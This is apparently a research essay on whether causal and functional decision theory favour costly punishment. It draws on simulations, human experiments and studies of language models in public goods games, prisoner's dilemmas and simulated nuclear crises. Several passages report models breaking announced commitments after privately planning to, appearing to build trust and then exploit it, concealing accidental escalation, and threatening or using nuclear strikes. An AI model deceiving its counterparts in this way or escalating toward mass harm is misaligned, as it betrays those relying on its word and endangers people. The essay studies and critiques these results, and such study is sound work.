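In standard game theory, what a player does in one round can affect only how others treat her later. But if her opponent can see even a little of how she makes decisions, planning to cheat him may make him trust her less in the same round. Topper calls this an instantaneous reputational cost and argues that a CDT agent ignores it.

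The first simulation is a one-off prisoner's dilemma with 10,000 agents, divided equally between FDT agents, agents that always cooperate, and agents that always defect. Topper uses the defectors to represent CDT. Two agents get 7 points each if both cooperate and 4 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. Before choosing, each agent gets a signal that identifies the other's type correctly 90 per cent of the time. The FDT agents cooperate only if the signal indicates another FDT agent. In the first generation, they average 6.8 points, compared with 6.1 for the defectors and 3.1 for the cooperators.

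The advantage depends on the signal's accuracy. When the signal was right 60 per cent of the time or less, the FDT agents never cooperated and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65 per cent, they eventually took over. They also took over when defectors started with a majority of about nine to one, but only if random mutations occasionally changed an agent's type. Otherwise, the defectors kept their lead.

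Topper's second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. He began with 3,000 agents, half following FDT and half CDT, and a predictor who was right 99 per cent of the time. FDT spread so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same even when he started with only CDT agents. He then ran the game six times with random payoffs and accuracies. FDT quickly dominated in three of the runs, with predictor accuracies as low as 69 per cent.

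In the third game, everyone tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. The agents that guess at random soon die out, and the population settles at about 78 per cent FDT and 22 per cent CDT. Once only those two kinds are left, they all guess zero and do equally well.

None of these games lets an agent give up some of its own payoff to harm another, so they don't show whether costly punishers would spread. Punishers probably would spread if people could read each agent with 90 per cent accuracy, since punishers would then do much better than lenient agents in the punishment game. If people knew only how common punishers were, though, lenient agents would do better, because they would benefit from the fear of punishment without sacrificing any payoff to punish others.

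Topper's results in the prisoner's dilemma also show little about how an agent should reason. An agent that followed the rule "cooperate if the signal indicates FDT" would earn as much as an FDT agent if it sent the same signal. A causal reasoner who foresaw the game could adopt that rule beforehand, but Topper's defectors cannot change their behaviour. Critics of the selection argument think that wherever FDT agents would gain resources by being predictable, CDT agents who foresaw the situation could commit to the same behaviour and gain them too.

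The critics add that success by FDT's own measure of expected utility doesn't mean that FDT agents will be selected. Whether a market or training process rewards such agents is an empirical question, and some trial-and-error methods of training AI systems are known to favour CDT-like behaviour in Newcomb-like problems.

Topper's instantaneous cost may also be less of a problem for CDT than he suggests. If A can read B's intention before she moves, B's intention to punish affects what she does, so CDT gives him a reason to have it. B may be unable to form that intention, as Kavka's toxin puzzle suggests, but this is a different problem from failing to notice its benefits. Once A has defected, his intention can no longer affect her decision.

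### A forecaster who runs no simulation

How far these arguments extend depends on how real predictors work. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be nearly perfect only by simulating a person's thoughts. If a mind depends on how it works and not on what it is made of, the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that she was simulated. Neal thinks that CDT would then recommend taking one box. But a predictor that only had to be fairly accurate could use statistical patterns in people's histories and characteristics. The agent could not then be a simulation, and Neal thinks she should take both boxes.

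By the same reasoning, a causal reasoner should be more willing to punish someone who might have simulated him than someone who predicted his behavior from statistics. The approach of Cooper and colleagues could make him punish in both cases, but he would have to believe that he might himself be a statistical forecast. They suggest that an agent might reasonably identify with anything that is bound to behave as it does, though many causal decision theorists would probably find this hard to accept.

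It is also uncertain whether FDT would recommend punishing someone who used statistics to predict the punisher's decision. Suppose A has records of thousands of programs and has noticed that those with a certain kind of training tend to punish. Her forecast about B is then correlated with his decision, but it might depend only on how he was trained and not on how he decides. FDT agents are supposed to ignore such correlations, but there is no agreed way to distinguish them from the ones an agent should consider.

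The disagreement is clearest when A predicts B's decision by analysing B's code without running it. Suppose B is a bargaining program whose makers did not expect this and gave it no way to change itself. A wrongly predicts that B will be lenient, and defects. B could not have committed itself beforehand, and it has no reason to think it is a simulation. CDT and EDT recommend letting the defection pass, while FDT recommends punishing A if analyses like A's are usually right. Makers who reasoned causally might well rewrite B before the next inspection, but CDT would still give B no reason to punish this defection.

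## People and language models offered a costly sanction

Economists have often tested whether people will pay to harm someone who has taken advantage of them, and researchers have more recently given language models the same choice. Many of these experiments use a public goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a pot that benefits everyone.

In one common version, four players each get 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Each player chooses how many to put in the pot and keeps the rest. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each of the four players, so a player who contributes a token loses 0.6 and the other three gain 1.2 between them. If everybody contributes everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all her tokens while the others contribute everything, she ends with 44 and they end with 24 each.

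People usually start by contributing about half their tokens and contribute less in later rounds. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses data from 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland, whose average contribution fell by 0.91 tokens a round.

Contributions stay much higher when players can punish each other. After seeing what everybody contributed, a player may spend one token to take three from somebody else. This is the same ratio as in the punishment game, where B gives up 2 to take 6 from A. A free rider gains 12 tokens by keeping all 20, so the others can cancel this gain by spending a total of 4. In the human experiments that Teo cites, people contributed about 15 tokens in the last round with punishment and about 3 without it.

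A causal reasoner could have good reason to punish in the earlier rounds. If spending 4 tokens made a free rider contribute all 20 in the next round, the punisher would get back 8. Each player would still prefer somebody else to pay for the punishment, and in the last round the punisher gains nothing from it.

In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter changed the groups after every round so that people never met the same partner twice. People still paid to punish those who contributed little, even though only others might benefit later if the offender behaved better.

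### A taste for punishing

The simplest explanation is that people want to punish those who exploit them. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment largely to anger. Schwarz pointed out that a causal reasoner who values revenge enough will punish a defection, and that anyone who knows this will find the threat credible.

An experimenter can control how much money people gain or lose by punishing, but not how much they enjoy it. Someone's choice to give up money to punish a stranger therefore doesn't show which decision theory they followed. They could be a causal reasoner who wanted revenge, or someone who had never thought about the consequences. They might also be following a habit that served them well among neighbours and colleagues, whom they would meet again.

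FDT does not obviously explain why people punish strangers either, because players in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could only guess how common punishers were. FDT could still recommend punishment to a player who thought many of the others reasoned as he did, because his decision procedure would then affect how common punishment was. But it is hard to see how he could estimate the number of such players.

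Failing to punish is equally ambiguous. A causal reasoner without a taste for revenge would not punish the defection, and neither would an FDT agent who thought that nobody had predicted his response. These ambiguities also apply to language models, which may have learned to imitate angry people, forgiving people or game theorists.

### Sanctions that do not deter

Teo gave the four-player game to six models from the Qwen 2.5 family, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. In each condition, 24 groups of four agents played ten rounds. In the version with punishment, an agent could assign up to ten points to each of the other three, and each point took one token from the punisher and three from the target.

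In the last round, all six models contributed slightly less when they could punish than when they could not.

| Model size | Last contribution without punishment | Last contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 |
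| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 |

The last column helps explain why. Three of the models punished generous agents more than selfish ones, which gave everybody a reason to contribute less. Some people do this too, and researchers have found it more common in some societies than in others. Only the largest model clearly tended to punish those who contributed little. Teo warns that these patterns are unstable, since they changed with model size and prompt wording.

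Among people, a free rider who has been punished may punish a generous player in revenge. Teo looked for this in the models by correlating the punishment an agent received in one round with the punishment it gave in the next. The correlation was close to zero for every model, ranging from −0.13 to 0.12, and Teo concludes that the models were not retaliating.

However, the experiment gave them little chance to retaliate. Punishment was anonymous, so an agent didn't know who had punished it. The prompt that Teo prints for the punishment decision shows what each agent contributed in the current round but not earlier punishments, so an agent that saw only this prompt could not have retaliated.

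The prompts for choosing a contribution have a similar problem, because the versions Teo prints do not mention that punishment will follow. If the agents saw only these prompts, they had no threat to respond to in the first round, and in later rounds they could have noticed the punishment only through its effect on their earnings. The parser also recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number in a model's answer, so the agents may have punished more than the data show.

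The models' behavior does not look like careful causal reasoning either. When Teo told the 32-billion-parameter model that it was in the final round, it kept contributing its usual amount at all but one of the settings Teo tried. A causal reasoner who cared only about its own tokens would have contributed nothing. Teo cites a benchmark of twenty-five models in which more capable models stopped cooperating in the last round, so this may be a limitation of small, older models.

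### Groups that preferred rewards

In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk and colleagues let people choose in each round between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Most people first chose the group without sanctions, but by the end about 93 per cent were in the group that allowed them. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with language models.

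Seven agents played for 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens to divide between itself and its group's pot, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally. An agent that had joined the sanctioning group could then spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing the other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took away three.

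The table shows the results for humans and some of the models. A free rider is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose the sanctioning group | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
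| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise that models trained to reason at length before answering cooperated less than the others. Agents using o1-mini often wrote that contributing nothing was their best option, and their contributions eventually fell to zero. At medium reasoning effort, however, o3-mini always joined the sanctioning group and was never classed as a free rider, though it rarely contributed more than about half its tokens. The results for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to current models.

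The models differed from people most clearly in preferring rewards to punishments. Llama contributed as much as people did while giving many more rewards than punishments. A group can exchange rewards without losing any tokens, but it loses four tokens in total for each one spent on punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understood deterrence or were merely looking for pleasant exchanges.

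The average payoffs give a rough idea of how much the agents punished, which the ratio doesn't show. Without any punishment, an agent's average payoff would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. Llama agents would then have averaged about 51 tokens a round, but they got 47. The gap of about four tokens implies that each agent spent about one token a round on punishment. The same calculation gives almost nothing for GPT-4o and about 2.6 tokens for o3-mini at high effort. The o3-mini agents averaged 37 tokens, fewer than the 40 they would have got if nobody had contributed or punished.

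These punishments may not have been costly in the long run. Agents had different labels in every round, so none could build a personal reputation, but they could see how others had used sanctions in previous rounds. In a group of seven, an agent that made a free rider contribute all 20 tokens would gain about 4.6 tokens a round. Cancelling the free rider's gain takes slightly more than 5 tokens of punishment, so even a selfish causal reasoner could benefit from punishing if the effect lasted for two rounds.

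The free riders are also hard to classify. All seven agents in each o1-mini group used the same model. An evidential reasoner who knew this might have contributed, because its own choice was good evidence about what the other six would do. The prompts did not tell the agents that they were playing with copies of themselves, so their decision to contribute nothing does not show that they would have rejected this argument.

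### Threats made by GPT-5.2

The studies described so far did not let players tell each other what they would do. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them with GPT-5.2. Some could not send messages, some could chat before the first round of each game, and others could chat before every round. One group played and chatted with other people instead.

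In each round, both players got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the other got nothing. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, and everybody played seven games.

Chatting with GPT-5.2 made people much more cooperative. They cooperated in 49 per cent of rounds without chat, 84 per cent if they could chat before the first round, and 85 per cent if they could chat before every round. Those who chatted with another person before every round cooperated 76 per cent of the time.

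Anwar and Georgalos also report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half their threats to punish. However, their detailed results show that most of the threats came from GPT-5.2. In the games with chat before every round, the model made threats in about 544 of its 849 sets of messages (64.1 per cent), while human players did so in about 14 of their 849 (1.6 per cent).

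The figure of one half comes from 108 cases in which a player made a threat after the partner had defected in the previous round. The player then defected in 54 of them. People made only about 14 threats in total, so at least 94 of the 108 cases must have involved threats by GPT-5.2. The model defected in between 43 and 57 per cent of its own cases, depending on how often people defected in theirs.

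Even this may underestimate how often GPT-5.2's actions matched its messages. Suppose a person defects, and the model replies that it will cooperate this time but will defect if she defects again. If it then cooperates, it has done what it said, but the analysis would count this as a threat that it did not carry out. Anwar and Georgalos give no breakdown showing how often this happened.

GPT-5.2 also made about 510 of the 520 statements in these games that promised to cooperate if the other player did. When the other player did cooperate, the player who had made the promise cooperated 98 per cent of the time.

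The researchers' classifier detected no threats among people who chatted with each other, though tit for tat best described how about 40 per cent of them played. They may have thought it obvious that they would respond to a defection, or preferred not to sour a friendly exchange. People did make threats in Cooper and Kühn's pricing games, so the lack of threats here may reflect the setting more than a general human habit.

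When GPT-5.2 could not chat, it almost always responded to a defection by defecting, for an average of 2.4 rounds. In more than half of these cases, it kept defecting until the game ended. With chat before every round, the average punishment fell to 0.85 rounds, roughly as one would expect from Farrell and Maskin's work on renegotiation.

But defecting in this game isn't a costly punishment in the sense used here, because a player always gets more in the current round by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Any loss comes later, if the two fail to start cooperating again. A causal reasoner might carry out a threat to defect in order to get better treatment in future, or drop it because forgiveness seemed likely to work better. Either choice is also compatible with FDT.

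### When a model's word means little

A threat can also fail because the other side doesn't know how to interpret it. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues had groups of five agents play six games of ten rounds each. In every round, each agent privately wrote down its plan, announced a move to the others, and then chose its actual move. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6.

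How often the agents departed from their announcements depended heavily on the game. Claude never did so in a game where everyone's reward depended on whoever made the least effort, but did so 62 per cent of the time in a game where someone had to volunteer to give up some reward for the group. GPT-5.2 did so 15 per cent of the time in the least-effort game and 97 per cent of the time in one where diners split a restaurant bill.

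In the games where agents broke their word most often, they had written this into their private plans beforehand in over 90 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 was an exception in the volunteering game, where it had planned only 4.5 per cent of the times it broke its word. A written plan may not reliably show how a model reached its decision.

Someone who knows only what a model has announced may predict badly whether it will punish. Reading the model's private plan may improve the prediction a lot in some games and only a little in others. FDT's case for punishing depends on how accurate such predictions are, so it could apply to a model in one situation but not in another.

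In groups that mixed different models, misunderstandings could leave one agent much worse off than the others. In the restaurant game, Llama tended to order a cheap meal if the others said they would, but the others then ordered expensive ones. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. Llama did even worse when it heard all the others' announcements before making its own.

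The gap lasted for all ten rounds. Llama couldn't impose a separate penalty on the agents that misled it, and agents announced their own next moves, not how they would respond to others. The study therefore can't show whether any of these models would carry out a costly threat. It does suggest that one model's threat may fail to deter another even if the first model would carry it out.

### Cooperating with a similar agent

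The models in these experiments were not told how similar the other players' reasoning was to their own. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a score from 0 to 100 per cent for how similar the other player was to them, then asked them to play a prisoner's dilemma once. They collected ten answers from each model at each similarity score.

CDT recommends defecting whatever the score, but EDT and FDT can both recommend cooperating with a player who is likely to make the same choice.

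Kundu and colleagues describe this reasoning with a number *b*, the chance that if one player changes strategy, the other will make the same change. In Critch's example, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If both plan to cooperate, a player who switches to defecting expects *b* × 1 + (1 − *b*) × 3, or 3 − 2*b*. This is less than the 2 she would get by cooperating if *b* is greater than one half, so in that case she should keep cooperating.

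When Kundu and colleagues did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. Six of the nine models always defected at a similarity score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80 per cent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but never at 100 per cent. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

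The models' written reasoning fits these results. As the score rose, they more often argued that two similar players would make the same choice, so both would do better by cooperating. They seldom wrote that they were trying to help the group. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, and therefore defected, as CDT recommends.

But some models cooperated for much worse reasons. In another version, Kundu and colleagues told the models that they had measured similarity by comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Such a score does not help predict how two players will act in a prisoner's dilemma. Of the five models tested, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that they should disregard it, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Some models also cooperated after learning that a similarity score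 existed but was unavailable.

The models judged for themselves how similar another model was to them after seeing its answers and reasoning on a set of questions. They generally rated it as highly similar, even on a difficult exam where the two had often given different answers. A model that cooperates because of a high similarity score may therefore be responding to a label that sounds friendly instead of reasoning about what the other player's choice depends on.

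Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing FDT, but it provides little evidence about punishment. EDT and FDT differ on what to do after seeing a defection, but here both players choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's move before choosing. A model that cooperated with its twin at every score above one half might punish a defection or leave it unpunished.

Similarity also plays a different role in the punishment game. A can predict B without reasoning like him, and two agents that reason alike may behave differently because one is deciding whether to defect and the other whether to punish. Similarity would help mainly by letting A predict B's choice from what she would do in his place. If her predictions were usually right, B would have a reason to punish under FDT.

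### An experiment that would separate the theories

A better test would use a single round of the punishment game in which B sees a defection and nobody else will learn how he responds. The experimenter would vary only how accurately A had predicted B.

To keep the test simple, A could be a program that defects if a forecaster expects B to be lenient and cooperates otherwise. B would know this rule, the payoffs and how often the forecaster had been right about players like him, both those who punished and those who did not. With the usual payoffs, FDT again recommends punishing if the forecaster is right more than about 58 per cent of the time, while CDT and EDT recommend not punishing, however accurate the forecaster is.

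Someone who likes punishing would also punish, but the accuracy of the forecast should make little difference to his choice. The table compares players who care only about their payoffs, under each of the three theories, with a causal reasoner who values revenge at 5.

| What B knows | CDT and EDT | FDT | CDT with a taste for revenge worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are right 50% of the time, and punishing costs 2 | Let it pass | Let it pass | Punish |
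| Forecasts are right 90% of the time, and punishing costs 2 | Let it pass | Punish | Punish |
| Forecasts are right 90% of the time, and punishing costs 20 | Let it pass | Punish | Let it pass |
| The forecaster expects leniency from everyone and is right 90% of the time | Let it pass | Let it pass | Punish |

In the third row, the high cost raises FDT's threshold to 83 per cent, but the forecaster's accuracy is still above it. An FDT agent should therefore give up 20 to punish, although a moderately vengeful person would not. In the last row, B's policy does not affect the forecast, so FDT gives him no reason to punish. A player who punished in the second row but not in the last would be responding to more than the stated figure of 90 per cent.

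To distinguish CDT from EDT, the experimenter could have B use the automatic device described earlier. B would set it after A has moved but before seeing A's move. The same player could face both versions.

The forecasts should be genuine, because a player who suspected a trick would have reason to ignore them. With a language model, the experimenter could privately ask one copy what it would do after a defection and use its answer to predict another copy. The experimenter could make the forecasts less accurate by replacing some with coin tosses. But if the model often gave different answers to the same question, even a copy might predict it poorly.

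A causal reasoner might punish a defection because it thinks it could be the copy. Asking the copy about a future defection, instead of showing it one, would also remove this reason to punish. The experimenter would need to check that the model understood and believed that the copy had only answered a question.

It would be harder to convince a model than a person that nobody was keeping a record. Researchers normally save a model's answers, and its developers might use them to train later versions. A causal reasoner could therefore punish because it cared about its successors or about how people saw it. People may also worry about what an experimenter thinks of them, but an experimenter can pay them without knowing who made which choice.

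People in these experiments play for money, but it isn't clear that points give a language model any incentive. The experimenter could tell the model to maximise its own points in this round alone. If it then never punished defection, it might be following CDT, or it might have interpreted the instruction as telling it to ignore earlier events. Asking it to maximise the average points of everyone given the same instruction would be no better, because that would come close to telling it to choose a policy.

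Models' training data probably also includes arguments about Newcomb's problem, and a model that recognised the set-up might repeat one. The experimenter could describe the game as a dispute with a supplier who had studied the firm's past decisions, and check whether the model made the same choices. She could also include a meaningless forecast based on coin tosses, as Kundu and colleagues did. If the model punished as often after that forecast as after an accurate one, it would not be following FDT.

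## Language models in simulated military crises

In public goods games, models could fine each other a few tokens. In two studies from 2026, they commanded simulated armed forces. One study let them threaten each other and strike back over many turns, while the other ended the game at the first attack.

### A tournament of nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

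On every turn, both players simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a value, which the models did not see. Complete surrender was −95, a return to pre-crisis positions 0, all-out conventional war 100, a nuclear strike on a military target 450, and a nuclear attack on cities 1000. The player who chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

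Each turn, each model assessed both sides and forecast the opponent's next move. It then wrote a signal announcing its own move, which could include a conditional threat, and chose an action that did not have to match the signal. The opponent saw the signal only on the following turn, together with the action, so the announcement couldn't affect the opponent's simultaneous move. A conditional threat could still affect later moves.

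| | Claude | GPT-5.2 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with explicit reasoning about commitment | 85% | 62% | 71% |
| References to credibility per game | 9.2 | 4.1 | 6.8 |
| Actions that matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Actions that went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Actions that fell short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

The first two rows partly reflect Payne's prompts. He told the models to rate their opponent's credibility on every turn, and in some scenarios he warned them that allies were watching for signs of weakness.

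Payne compares signals with actions at different levels of the ladder only for Claude. When Claude acted below 200, its action matched its signal in 84 per cent of cases, fell short of it in 13 per cent and exceeded it in 3 per cent. Between 200 and 500, its action matched its signal in only 27 per cent of cases and exceeded it in 70 per cent. Above 500, its action matched its signal in 40 per cent of cases and exceeded it in the other 60 per cent. Payne thinks that Claude deliberately built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later.

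His measure of consistency may account for some of this pattern. He counted an action as matching the signal if the two were within 50 points of each other, so a model could announce limited sanctions (20), start exchanging artillery fire (60), and still count as consistent. Between 175 and 950, neighbouring rungs are at least 75 points apart, so even a one-rung difference counted as a mismatch.

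Payne also counted 285 explicit conditional threats, of which GPT-5.2 made 241. Opponents de-escalated on the turn after 27 per cent of the threats. He doesn't say how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them, so it is hard to tell whether the threats had any effect. He writes that GPT-5.2 consistently failed to back up its threats, but doesn't count how often each model carried out a threat once its condition was met.

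### A reputation for passivity

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In these, GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it. Its opponents found it highly credible, so they expected it to hold back, like a chain store known for sharing its markets. In open-ended games against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four it played and Claude won all six.

The other twelve games had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20, and whoever held more territory then won. GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline, and Claude lost four of its six. GPT-5.2's median highest rung per game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one.

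GPT-5.2's earlier restraint seems to have misled its opponents. In one game, Claude was 3.98 points ahead on the second-to-last turn and took GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened to destroy Claude's cities, and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and wrote that there was "no future turn to recover". It used a nuclear weapon and won.

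A causal reasoner who wanted to win could have done the same. The opponent cannot respond to a move on the final turn, so escalating then brings territory without risk of retaliation. This is the usual reason for defecting in the last round of a repeated game.

But GPT-5.2's behaviour may have changed because of the scenarios that had deadlines, rather than the deadlines themselves. Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the two effects. In one of these scenarios, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

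### Accidents and repeated runs

Once a player chose a rung at 125 or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would push its action up by one to three rungs. Only that player learned of the accident. Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended.

The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that these accidents could only make a model look more aggressive. They caused two of the tournament's three all-out nuclear attacks. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one case and 725 in the other, yet Payne writes at one point that it "proved willing to reach 1000".

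The second case also raises doubts about Payne's account of deception. GPT-5.2 signalled 725 and chose 725, but the record shows an action of 1000. Because the recorded action differed from the signal, Payne presents the case as the moment when GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation for not doing what it said.

Payne's most widely reported figure is that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games, but he counted every action at 450 or above as tactical nuclear use, including two rungs at which a player only threatens a strategic strike. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* noted that the paper had not been peer-reviewed.

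A later study suggests that chance could explain some of the differences between models. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, to recommend a course of action in 76 crises. They gave each model every prompt five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not others. Payne spread his 21 games over seven scenarios, so he could repeat few if any of the matches.

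The models in that benchmark recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model. This does not contradict Payne's results, because Jensen and colleagues asked for a single piece of advice, with no opponent to respond and no territory to win.

### A game that ends at the first attack

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game. In each period, two agents choose at the same time whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. An agent does best by attacking while the other does nothing. Peace is the second-best outcome, both attacking is the third, and being attacked while doing nothing is the worst. Games lasted at most ten periods, but in the basic version the agents did not know this.

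Chupilkin changed one feature of the game at a time, adding a third agent, announcing that it would last exactly ten periods, or letting the agents send public messages. Each model played 20 games of each version. The table shows how many games ended in an attack. The figures for individual models are calculated from the averages and differences he reports.

| | Basic version | Third agent | Known last period | Public messages |
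|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All games | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Adding a third agent makes an attack more likely partly because there is one more player who might attack. If each agent had attacked as readily as in the basic version, about 71 per cent of the three-agent games would have ended in an attack. The actual share was ten percentage points higher, which suggests that the models also became more willing to attack. Claude Sonnet, which had never attacked in the basic version, did so in some of the three-agent games.

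Chupilkin credits public messages with helping the agents build trust and shared expectations. The timing of the attacks makes this doubtful. The number of games with an attack in the first period fell from 51 to 33 out of 80, which accounts for the entire reduction, but the agents could not read each other's messages until the second period. Perhaps the prospect of communicating made the models more trusting, or the changed prompt made them think of cooperation.

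### Unravelling without punishment

All 80 games with a known last period ended in an attack. Backward induction predicts an attack by the tenth period, because by then attacking is better whatever the other agent does. Whether it predicts an attack in the first period depends on whether payoffs from peaceful periods accumulate, which the prompt did not specify.

Suppose that attacking alone is worth 4, peace 3, mutual attack 2 and being attacked 1. If only the period in which the game ends counts toward the payoff, an agent in the ninth period can get 4 by attacking a peaceful opponent, but only 2 if it waits until the tenth, when both attack. So it attacks, and the same reasoning applies in every earlier period, as it did for the chain store.

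If payoffs accumulate across periods, an agent that waits gets 3 in the ninth period and 2 in the tenth, for a total of 5, which is better than the 4 it would get by attacking. Two agents who trusted each other could then keep the peace for nine periods, and each would have 27 before the final attack. Attacking at once would still be the best reply to an agent that was about to attack, so backward induction alone would not determine what they should do.

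Sixty of the 80 games ended in the first period and only one in the tenth. Some models wrote out the backward-induction argument in full, and Chupilkin classed 27 per cent of the private explanations in this version as backward induction. One would expect these results from a causal reasoner who thought that only the final outcome counted, but also from a model that recognised a textbook problem and gave the textbook answer.

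The victim of an attack in this game never gets another turn, so it cannot retaliate as a long-term partner could, or build a reputation for retaliating as the chain store could. An attacker risks losing only the peaceful periods that might have followed. In one game where the agents could exchange messages, GPT-5 proposed that either agent should give one round's notice before attacking, but neither could have punished the other for breaking this rule.

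### Retaliation with nothing left to gain

Payne's players usually had something to gain by striking back. A player that answered a strike with a more severe one won territory. In Claude's game against itself, one side was almost 4 points behind on turn 5 and won on turn 7. CDT can recommend that kind of retaliation because it may still change the result. A submarine commander who opens a letter of last resort can't save his country by retaliating, because it has already been destroyed.

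Payne describes no decision that matches the commander's. A player that suffered a decisive blow had no turn left to respond, and on the final turn before a deadline both players could still affect who won. Gemini launched the only deliberate all-out nuclear attack, on the fourth turn of a game against GPT-5.2, but the attack was preemptive.

GPT-5.2's choice of 950 comes closest. It chose this on the fifth turn against Gemini in the same scenario, but Payne does not make clear whether this was the same game. If it was, GPT-5.2 was responding to an all-out attack. But GPT-5.2 could still have won, and 950 was a final warning, which an accident turned into a strike.

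On the last turn of another game, Gemini also threatened to destroy GPT-5.2's population centres, writing that "we either win together or perish together". It did not carry out the threat, and the game ended before GPT-5.2 could read it.

Writing about commitment did not commit the models in Payne's simulation, because they had none of Schelling's devices for binding themselves and made a new choice every turn. When Claude wrote that rivals around the world would notice if it backed down, it was giving an ordinary causal reason for standing firm, which the scenario had supplied.

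The models may also have been acting out a role. Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable and prone to dramatic gestures, and Gemini made several of its remarks about the value of seeming unpredictable while playing this leader. Payne replies that every model played both leaders, and that different models behaved very differently with the same prompts. This is good evidence that the prompts did not dictate what the models did. But all three models may still have been imitating strategists they had read about, since they could have imitated different ones. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from Cold War writing to treat smaller nuclear weapons as usable.

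Other studies have found that models' choices depend heavily on how a crisis is presented. In the simulated dispute over Greenland in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models escalated 10.7 per cent of the time in the basic version and 28.6 per cent when the prompt emphasised coercion. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that even the language of the prompt can affect whether a model recommends a launch. If a model retaliates under one description and holds back under another with the same payoffs, neither choice is good evidence that it follows a particular decision theory.

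FDT's case for retaliation also depends on whether the opponent would have predicted a different policy. Payne measured how well the models predicted each other. Their forecasts came within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 51 to 66 per cent of the time. But the models based these forecasts largely on the opponent's record, and an opponent with a different plan for the last turn could have had the same record.

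Researchers could adapt the experiment on prompt language to test retaliation. It scripts nine rounds of a crisis and leaves only the tenth and last to the model, which can then launch nuclear weapons at a country that has none. This tests willingness to strike first. In a revised version, the other country would have nuclear weapons and would already have launched them, and the model would be told that striking back could save nobody. Researchers could then vary how accurately the attacker had predicted the model's response.
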